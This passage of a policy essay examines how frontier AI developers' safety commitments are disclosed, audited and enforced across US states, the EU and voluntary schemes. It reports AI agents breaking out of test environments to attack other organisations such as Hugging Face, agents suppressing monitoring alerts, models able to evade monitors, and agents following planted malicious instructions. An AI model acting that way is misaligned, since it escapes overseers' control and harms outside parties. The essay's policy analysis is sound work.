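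- Specialists working for an insurer or a large customer can read the detailed results under a confidentiality agreement.
- Officials and their experts examine the test questions and the weaknesses of the monitoring software on Quillon's premises, without taking copies.

Developers have good reason to insist on the last layer. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, and stole unpublished company reports that traders used for profit. A state office that held records of every leading developer's unfixed weaknesses would be a more dangerous target. The authority could keep only a digital fingerprint of the most sensitive pages. If it later obtained the pages, it could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered them.

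The third layer is more doubtful. It would help a hospital decide whether to use Quillon's model, but the hospital couldn't warn other hospitals about what it had read. The public layer therefore has to include every fact that would change an ordinary customer's decision, even if the evidence for it stays confidential.

Someone also has to stop developers from putting too much in the secret layers. Under the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of chemical releases, a factory may withhold a chemical's name as a trade secret, but it must publish the amount released and the chemical's general class. It must also give the Environmental Protection Agency the real name and a justification for withholding it. Anyone can ask the agency to review the claim, and a frivolous claim can lead to a penalty. An AI law could similarly let Quillon withhold how a test works but require it to disclose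 whether the test took place.

### Whether publication changes conduct

The Toxics Release Inventory is also the best-known test of whether publication makes companies behave better. Congress created it in 1986, and the first figures came out in 1989. James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals listed throughout that period fell by about 45%.

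It is unclear how much of that fall came from publication. Factories across the country had to start reporting at the same time, so there is no good comparison group, and Congress tightened the law on air pollution in 1990. Some of the reported improvement also wasn't real. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton found that large reductions in companies' reports didn't always show up in readings from government air monitors. Lori Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories that fell below the reporting threshold and no longer had to file. AI developers could respond in similar ways, for example by narrowing their frameworks so that they had fewer breaches to report.

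A study of drinking water had a better comparison group. American water suppliers must write a yearly report on water quality, but only those serving at least 10,000 people must mail it to their customers. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that the mailing requirement reduced violations by 30% to 44%. Larger suppliers may differ from smaller ones in other ways, but the result suggests a report does more good if it reaches people who care about it, and few of a hospital's managers will check Quillon's website every month for an audit report.

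There is also evidence on the effects of publishing an authority's own findings. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about employers it had fined more than a set amount, which was $40,000 in many regions. Matthew Johnson compared cases just above and below the cut-off. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson calculated that the agency would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same effect.

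These employers feared an agency that could also inspect and fine them, so publication alone probably wouldn't have worked as well. The leading AI developers already watch each other closely, and five or six companies may not react like thousands of local businesses. The evidence gives reasonable support for publishing specific, comparable facts where customers, investors or rivals will see them, but much less for publishing long safety documents that each company writes in its own way.

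### What a usable register would contain

A register for frontier AI would be cheap to run. If ten developers each published ten documents a year, officials would have about two to process each week. New York could probably create one under the rule-making power that Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe. A useful register would contain:

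- an entry for every large developer and every document due from it, so that a missing one leaves a visible gap;
- the official filing date and a permanent copy of every version, with the changes marked;
- a notice from the verifier on the day it delivers an audit report, so that the developer can't conceal when the 30 days began;
- the same basic facts for every audit, including the period and models covered, the verifier's name, the assurance level, the conclusion and the number of material deviations;
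- the reason for each redaction, and a procedure for challenging it;
- the developer's response to each finding, and the date on which a verifier confirmed the repair;
- a free download in a standard format, and email alerts for anyone who wants to follow a developer.

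## Enforcing against developers that do not comply

A good register could show every reader that Quillon let its staff use a model it hadn't tested, but Quillon would pay a penalty only if an official proved the breach and a court upheld the result. No frontier developer seems to have paid one yet under the safety laws that require these reports.

### From suspicion to penalty

In California, a case against Quillon would go through five stages:

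1. Someone notices a possible breach and tells the attorney general, who alone can sue under SB 53.
2. The attorney general collects evidence. He can issue a subpoena for the test log and ask a judge to enforce it if Quillon refuses.
3. A court decides whether Quillon broke the law, unless the two sides settle first.
4. The court sets a penalty, which depends on how serious the violation was.
5. Quillon can appeal, and a higher court may reduce the penalty or cancel it.

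A case can stop early if nobody with the right powers is involved. Without a verifier, nobody notices the skipped test. A journalist who suspects it can't demand the log. Quillon can ignore the opinion of an expert it invited to read the log, even if the expert is right. Even an Illinois auditor's finding wouldn't settle the matter in court. Quillon's lawyers could object that a written report is hearsay, so Larkfield's engineers would probably have to testify and answer questions about their methods.

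The chances at each stage multiply. Suppose an official has a 20% chance of learning about a breach and then a 50% chance of getting enough evidence, and half of the cases with enough evidence end in a penalty that survives appeal. Quillon then faces a 5% chance of paying a penalty for a breach (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). A verifier with access to the logs would mostly raise the first two chances.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

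For more than three years, New York City has had a law in effect under which companies choose their own auditors, post the results on their own websites and are investigated mainly when somebody complains. Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to score or filter job candidates. They have had to commission independent bias audits of these tools since July 5, 2023, according to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025). Employers must repeat the audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). An auditor who helped to build the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor, doesn't count as independent, but no authority checks whether auditors are competent.

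The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Employers may leave some past data out of the audit if they disclose that they did. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

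In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant would. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report (about 5%), and 13 had posted the notice to candidates (about 3%).

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that posted nothing might use no such tool, might believe it is exempt because a recruiter makes the final decision, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps hiring software is mostly fair by this measure, but employers with bad results may also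 have concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. The department relied on complaints and had received two complaints in two years. The auditors found one likely reason when they made test calls to the city's 311 complaint line. According to Employsome, a hiring website, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

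The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential breaches that the department had missed. Some of those employers may have had a good explanation, but if all 17 breaches were real, the department had caught one in 18, or about 6%, at the companies it reviewed. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that DiNapoli called the enforcement "ineffective". According to his newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had trouble identifying breaches when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits.

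The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A year of unaudited use could therefore cost an employer about $547,000, probably far more than an audit. But with only two complaints in two years, few employers had reason to worry about being fined.

The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but it might help more to change the law so that every large employer must file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Failing to file would then be a violation that a clerk could spot, and the city could prosecute false statements. Enforcement is easier for frontier AI in one respect, because a state has to watch a handful of developers instead of thousands of employers, but a test skipped inside a developer is harder to find than a missing web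 page.

### The first accusation under SB 53

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) gives a detailed account of the dispute, which concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

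OpenAI answered that the framework requires these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Its tests and internal experts indicated that the model lacked this autonomy, although OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity.

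The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the allegation since.

An auditor with access to OpenAI's files could have settled part of this dispute by examining the autonomy tests and checking how staff had understood the clause before the accusation. The argument about ambiguity would have looked much weaker if staff had treated the safeguards as compulsory in their emails, and the accusation would have looked much weaker if they had always read the clause as OpenAI now does. The Midas Project had only the public documents and no power to demand more.

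Recognising auditors wouldn't settle what the clause means, which is a legal question. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. A legislature could apply the same rule to safety frameworks, which would give developers a reason to write clear promises.

Private watchdogs can also face legal demands from the developers they monitor. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on the Midas Project, Encode and others who had supported SB 53. According to The Decoder, the groups saw this as intimidation, while OpenAI said it was preserving evidence for its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Whatever the motive, a small nonprofit that has to hire lawyers has less money for reviewing system cards.

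### The European Commission's first steps

The European Commission can act against developers without first persuading a judge. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its defence. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

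The AI Office used these powers within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose law firm represents developers, dates the first formal requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. One set of requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. Officials could spot a missing summary without inspecting the company, because the law says exactly what each company has to publish.

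In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, spoke publicly about the requests. The AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems, after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies. One difficulty is that the Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't cover what an unreleased model does in a test. The Commission could answer that the company sells other models in Europe and has signed a code that covers a model's whole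 life.

The Commission is also trying to depend less on what companies tell it. It is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also set up a panel of 60 independent experts and confidential tools for complaints and whistleblowing, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission therefore has some means of detecting breaches, and it can compel evidence and make findings. No American state has a single body that can do all three.

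By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not announced a finding or a fine under these powers. The Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act, and at that pace its first AI fine would come in the second half of 2028. It does eventually penalize large companies, as in July 2026, when it ordered Google to pay €890 million under another digital law.

### Enforcement without verifiers

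Opponents of compulsory verification can fairly reply that officials can already use existing laws. The law bars companies from deceiving their customers about safety, whether they sell cars or AI models. Prosecutors can enforce that rule with subpoenas and expert witnesses, without waiting for a state agency to publish criteria for AI auditors.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, handles enforcement at the federal level. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas reportedly cover safety incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, and the agency plans to seek testimony from top executives,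 according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC does not seem to have sued yet. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company later violates it.

The states have moved faster. On August 4, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a coalition of attorneys general sent the company a letter accusing it of failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated (Office of the Iowa Attorney General, 2026). In October, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law over harm to ChatGPT users. California sued over the attack on November 16, four months after it happened.

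By then Attorney General Rob Bonta had learned from OpenAI that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI reported these incidents, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Still, an official inquiry can bring out important facts without a recognised auditor, as it did here.

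Bonta's two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. He alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring but knew its safeguards were inadequate. These older laws are useful here because an attack that injures nobody may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

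The suit seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total can be large because California courts can count one misleading campaign as many violations. In 2022 an appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. That case took seven years, from the state's filing in 2016 until the US Supreme Court declined to hear the company's last appeal in 2023, and an AI developer would replace its models many times in that period.

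Bonta can also enforce a binding agreement that applies only to OpenAI. In 2025 he cleared the company's restructuring in return for security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Other states can't count on getting a similar chance to negotiate commitments.

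No court has yet ruled on the California suit. Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times (Detrow and Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. But the public may never see that account if the parties settle before trial.

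A bigger limitation is that these cases began with a victim. Hugging Face noticed the intruders and told OpenAI. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, some only after independent researchers had found them. Quillon's skipped test harmed nobody outside the company, so no outsider has a reason to complain.

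Deception law would also be hard to apply to Quillon, because its inaccurate summary went to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence and no customer read it. Quillon could reduce its legal risk further by saying less in public. A voluntary pledge such as the White House accord has no penalty of its own, but a company that publicly misstates how it keeps the pledge might break deception law.

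Suits like Bonta's may also discourage companies from admitting problems. According to the Associated Press, he cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. In September OpenAI had promised to disclose incidents even when it wasn't sure they mattered. Its lawyers may advise against that if each disclosure becomes evidence in court. An attorney general could preserve the incentive to disclose by adopting Kaplow and Shavell's lower penalty for companies that report themselves.

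### Whistleblowers

Employees may be better than auditors at noticing some breaches. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. The comparison is a little unfair to auditors because it omits frauds that executives never attempted for fear of an audit. But it shows that a system with auditors still needs whistleblowers.

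SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns. Quillon's training engineers may fall outside that group. California's general whistleblower law should still protect them if they reasonably believe the company has broken a law and report it to the authorities.

At Quillon, though, the engineers may know only about the extra training and the test team only about the test, so neither may realise there was a breach. An auditor's job includes putting such facts together. Whistleblowers are more likely to expose deliberate concealment, because the people hiding something know what it is.

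Paying whistleblowers could persuade more employees to come forward. In the same study, employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. If California offered the same share of a $1 million fine, an engineer would get at most $300,000, which may not make up for losing a career at the leading AI companies. So far, no public case under the frontier laws seems to have begun with a whistleblower.

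### How large a fine has to be

Since Gary Becker's work in 1968, economists have reasoned that a fine deters a company that weighs costs against benefits if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains from the breach. The table applies this rule to the maximum fines, first with the 5% chance from the example above. The last column uses a 35% chance, which assumes that an auditor notices 70% of breaches, the auditor's files supply enough evidence, and half of those cases end in a penalty.

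| Rule | Maximum fine | Gains it deters at 5% | Gains it deters at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, each violation; New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | Below $50,000 | Below $350,000 |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | Below $150,000 | Below $1.05 million |
| EU, for Quillon (3% of $2 billion) | $60 million | Below $3 million | Below $21 million |
| EU, for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | Below $30 million | Below $210 million |

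Suppose skipping the test lets Quillon launch a product a week early and earn an extra $1 million in profit. California's maximum fine would cancel that gain only if Quillon were certain to pay it. The EU's maximum fine would deter Quillon if the chance of having to pay it were above 1.7%.

In this example, good auditing deters violations as much as a sevenfold increase in fines would. It may also be easier to pass into law than higher fines. New York's lawmakers first approved fines of up to $10 million and $30 million in the RAISE Act, but the amended act cut them to $1 million and $3 million. Higher fines also discourage cooperation, since a company that faces ruin over an honest mistake will fight findings and tell the authorities as little as it can.

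The American fines may be larger than they look, because the maximum depends on how a court counts violations. If Quillon had skipped the test for all 200 versions it used in a year, a court might count one violation or 200, and the maximum in California would be $1 million or $200 million. No court has decided this yet. But the figures in the table are maximums, and a judge would probably impose much less for a first violation that did no harm.

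The rule also leaves out the customers, staff and insurance cover that a developer can lose after a public finding, and these losses may exceed the fine. It applies only to deliberate breaches, and Quillon's was a mistake. A larger fine would reduce such mistakes only if it led managers to spend more on preventing them.

### Orders to stop

An authority that can halt an activity doesn't have to rely on fines. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways with immediate effect, after videos of traffic violations spread online. The department didn't have to win a lawsuit first, because driverless cars need its permit. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) reports that Waymo then took its cars off freeways in its other markets as well.

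AI developers need no such permit, and California's attorney general has to ask a judge for an order. The European Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Quillon earns about $5.5 million a day, so a 30-day ban across all its markets would cost it about $164 million in revenue, well above the largest fine the EU could impose on it. But a ban would also hurt the hospitals that use the model, and it might do nothing about the breach, which involved a version that only Quillon's staff were using.

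A narrower order, requiring Quillon to stop using the untested version internally until it passed the test, would fit the case better. But if the authority has no technical staff and the state recognises no verifiers, the authority would have to take Quillon's word that the version had passed, too.

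## What to do where no recognised authority exists

A government without an AI law can't order Quillon to do anything, and several countries, including Britain and India, don't require safety reports. Estmark, an invented country of two million people, has no AI law. Its hospitals have started to use Quillon's model, and its health ministry must decide how far to rely on Quillon's safety claims. The ministry can turn to several substitutes for a recognised authority.

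| Substitute | Who receives the report | Who checks | Who publishes | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | A committee of the company's own board | An auditor the company hires | Nobody has to | No penalty |
| OECD reporting framework | The OECD | Nobody | The OECD | Nothing |
| Government testing institutes | The institute, by agreement | The institute, which tests models rather than compliance | The institute, in part | The institute can advise but not order |
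| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer or its assessor | Usually nobody | Higher premiums or no cover |
| Large buyers | The buyer | Whoever the contract names | Usually nobody | Damages or a lost contract |
| Certificate for AI management (ISO/IEC 42001) | The certifier | The certifier | The company shows the certificate but not the audit report | Suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |
| Another country's findings | The foreign authority | Whoever checks there | The foreign authority or the developer | Penalties there; the borrower can stop using the model |

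### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of each company's board is to read the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervision. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

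If Quillon had signed, its board committee would read Larkfield's finding about the skipped test and could tell managers to run it. That would be an improvement, but nobody outside the company would have a right to see the finding, so Estmark's ministry would not learn about it.

On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement cited by Reuters. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee "will aim" to have met to review compliance.

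These dates are in an awkward order, because the companies will hire auditors up to a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls, and the boards are to review compliance by the day those standards are due. The first reviews will therefore probably depend on what managers tell the directors. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that no date is set for finishing an audit. Faisal also reports that the companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

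Two of the six companies have named outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and OpenAI has its four agreements from November. Both mentioned the Accord when announcing these arrangements. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX don't appear to have named anyone by early December.

Anthropic gives METR and SecureBio quite different terms. Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and see roughly what its own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction. SecureBio has less access and needs Anthropic's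 approval to publish.

Critics say OpenAI gives assessors much narrower access than the "employee level" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR's story reposted by HeadTopics). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge but plausibly satisfies the Accord, and if he is right, the Accord requires very little.

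Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the signatories never defined who may do the assessments or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Her firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the text does leave these terms undefined. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't check Anthropic at all, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR. That seems too strong, because METR has found real errors in Anthropic's reports, and ending the arrangement after a bad finding would be embarrassing. But embarrassment is the only consequence, and a company in serious trouble might accept it.

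The task force could make the Accord more useful without a new law. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days after President Trump announced the task force on October 4, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That is about February 1, the day after the second deadline. The report could list which companies have hired an auditor, what each auditor may examine and whether its findings will become public. Estmark could ask the companies for the same facts in a letter.

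### Filing with the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the nearest thing to an international register. In October 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer the same questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Twenty organisations filed in the first round, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and several large Japanese companies.

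Nobody checks whether the answers companies give the OECD are true. Quillon could write that it tests models before internal use, and that would correctly describe its policy. The OECD also can't treat a missing report as a violation, because filing is voluntary.

The framework is still useful to a ministry with no staff for this work. Every company gets the same questions, so an official can compare two companies' answers and see which one avoided a question. A company will also find it hard to explain why it told the OECD one thing and a hospital another. Asking Quillon to file costs Estmark nothing. But a filing is only a self-report in a better format, and the ministry shouldn't let Quillon present it as an international endorsement.

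### Government testers

Unlike Estmark, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States have staff who can test a frontier model. The British institute started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the government's science department and isn't a regulator. CAISI, which also began as a safety institute and took its present name in June 2025, is part of the Commerce Department. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published their findings.

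Neither institute can stop a release, and President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews didn't change that, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Access to models also depends on companies' goodwill. Leading companies agreed at a summit in Britain to let governments test their models, but Politico reported months later, in April 2024, that several still hadn't given the British institute access to their models before release.

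The institutes also check different things from auditors. If Quillon gave the British institute the version Quillon had tested in March, the institute might confirm that this version can't evade the monitoring software and never learn that staff were using a later one. If the institute received the later version instead, it might discover that the model can evade its monitors, which an auditor couldn't learn by comparing logs. A ministry that reads an institute's report should therefore check whether its own hospitals use the version the institute tested.

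Testers don't need a developer's permission if anyone can download its model. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted malicious instructions than the American models CAISI tested. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as a victory for American AI, so readers in other countries may want a second opinion. They can get one because anyone can download the model and the British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect. A university in Estmark could run such tests itself, although it could test only the customer-facing version of Quillon's model.

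### Insurers and buyers

Insurers have done this kind of work before governments. In 1894, American fire insurers worried about electric lighting backed a small testing laboratory in Chicago that became Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers wanted its approval because customers and insurers asked for it.

Insurers could do the same for AI, but some would rather not cover it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Standard policy wording that lets insurers exclude harm from generative AI has been available in the United States since January 2026. An insurer that excludes AI can ignore Quillon's test logs. The insurers that do cover AI mostly insure against ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong information, and do not share what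 they learn.

Some assessments for this market are getting more demanding. Desai describes a new one from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents. It combines an established audit of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. This would suit a hospital that buys an AI agent to book appointments, but it wouldn't show whether Quillon had kept its safety promises inside the company.

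Large buyers can insist on more, because a contract can require almost anything the seller will accept. From the end of 2017, the US Defense Department required its contractors to meet a security standard for sensitive information, but it mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently doing what they had promised. The department then built a certification scheme with outside assessors for many contracts, and began writing it into new contracts in phases in November 2025. Moving from self-reports to compulsory outside checks took about eight years, even for a buyer that large.

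Estmark has much less influence. If its hospitals pay Quillon $2 million a year, or 0.1% of Quillon's revenue, Quillon might prefer losing them to opening its files. Ten such countries buying together would account for 1%, which might at least get them a meeting with someone senior. It also helps to ask for things Quillon can easily provide, such as copies of documents it already has to prepare for other governments.

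A contract can fill two of the gaps in the table. It can make the ministry a recipient, with a right to be told about incidents within 72 hours, and it can set consequences, such as damages for a false statement or a right to cancel. A court can enforce these terms even though the country has no AI law. Cancelling becomes difficult once the hospitals have built their work around the model, so the ministry should keep a way of working without it to make the threat of cancellation credible.

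### Certificates and professional standards

Quillon may instead show the ministry a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for how an organisation manages AI. The standard covers areas including who is responsible for AI risks, how the company assesses them and how it corrects mistakes. The certifier reads the company's documents, then visits to see whether staff follow them. It does a smaller check each year and repeats the full assessment after three years.

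The certificate is about the company's management, not how dangerous a model is. A certifier would confirm that Quillon has a procedure for testing models. It would find the skipped test only if it happened to sample that version, and its detailed findings would go to Quillon. The company also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer should read the scope.

Schellman, Desai's firm, certified Anthropic in January 2025, but Anthropic's agents still broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. A buyer who had taken the certificate as a promise of safe behaviour would have been wrong, though Schellman didn't necessarily make a mistake, because a well-run company can still have serious accidents. The certificate is most useful for choosing among small suppliers, because those without one often have no procedures at all.

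Britain is trying to professionalise AI assurance, the testing and auditing of AI systems. Its government published a plan for the field in September 2025, having counted 524 British firms in it a year earlier. The government considered accrediting firms, certifying their methods and certifying individual professionals. It preferred to start with the professionals because the standards needed for the other two options were still immature. A group of experts was to write a code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need, and the government set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

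Estmark could one day require its auditors to hold the British qualification, much as small countries accept foreign medical degrees. It then wouldn't have to judge each auditor's skill itself. The requirement wouldn't give the auditor access to Quillon or settle who pays.

### Borrowing another authority's work

Small countries already use larger countries' reviews when approving medicines. If at least two of five foreign regulators have approved a drug, Singapore's regulator can decide on it in about 60 working days, compared with 270 for a full evaluation. The company must show that the drug it wants to sell in Singapore is the same one the others approved. Singapore still makes its own decision and can refuse.

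Using another country's findings is usually called reliance, and a country can start doing it alone. Mutual recognition is a treaty under which each side accepts the other's findings, and it takes far longer. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed in principle to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. They had to rewrite that part of the agreement in 2017, and the American regulator didn't finish approving the inspectorates of all EU members until July 2019. Officials first had to watch each other's inspectors at work. The part of the 1998 agreement that covered electrical safety never worked.

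AI poses a more basic problem, because hardly any official judgements exist on whether a developer has complied. Until the Illinois audits begin or the European Commission announces a finding, Estmark will have to rely mainly on documents, test results from the institutes, and the work of METR and a few others.

When such judgements do arrive, the borrower will have to watch for several problems:

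- **Different law.** An Illinois auditor decides whether Quillon kept its own framework. Estmark may want to know whether the model gives safe advice to doctors, and a clean audit doesn't touch that.
- **No access.** Estmark would see the redacted audit report. It can't make Larkfield explain a blacked-out paragraph.
- **Inherited mistakes.** Aviation authorities around the world largely accepted American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, much of which the American regulator had delegated to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes killed 346 people. The EU grounded the plane a day before the Americans did and insisted on its own review before letting it fly again.
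- **Forum shopping.** If Estmark accepts a certificate from any country, developers will get theirs where the auditors ask the fewest questions.

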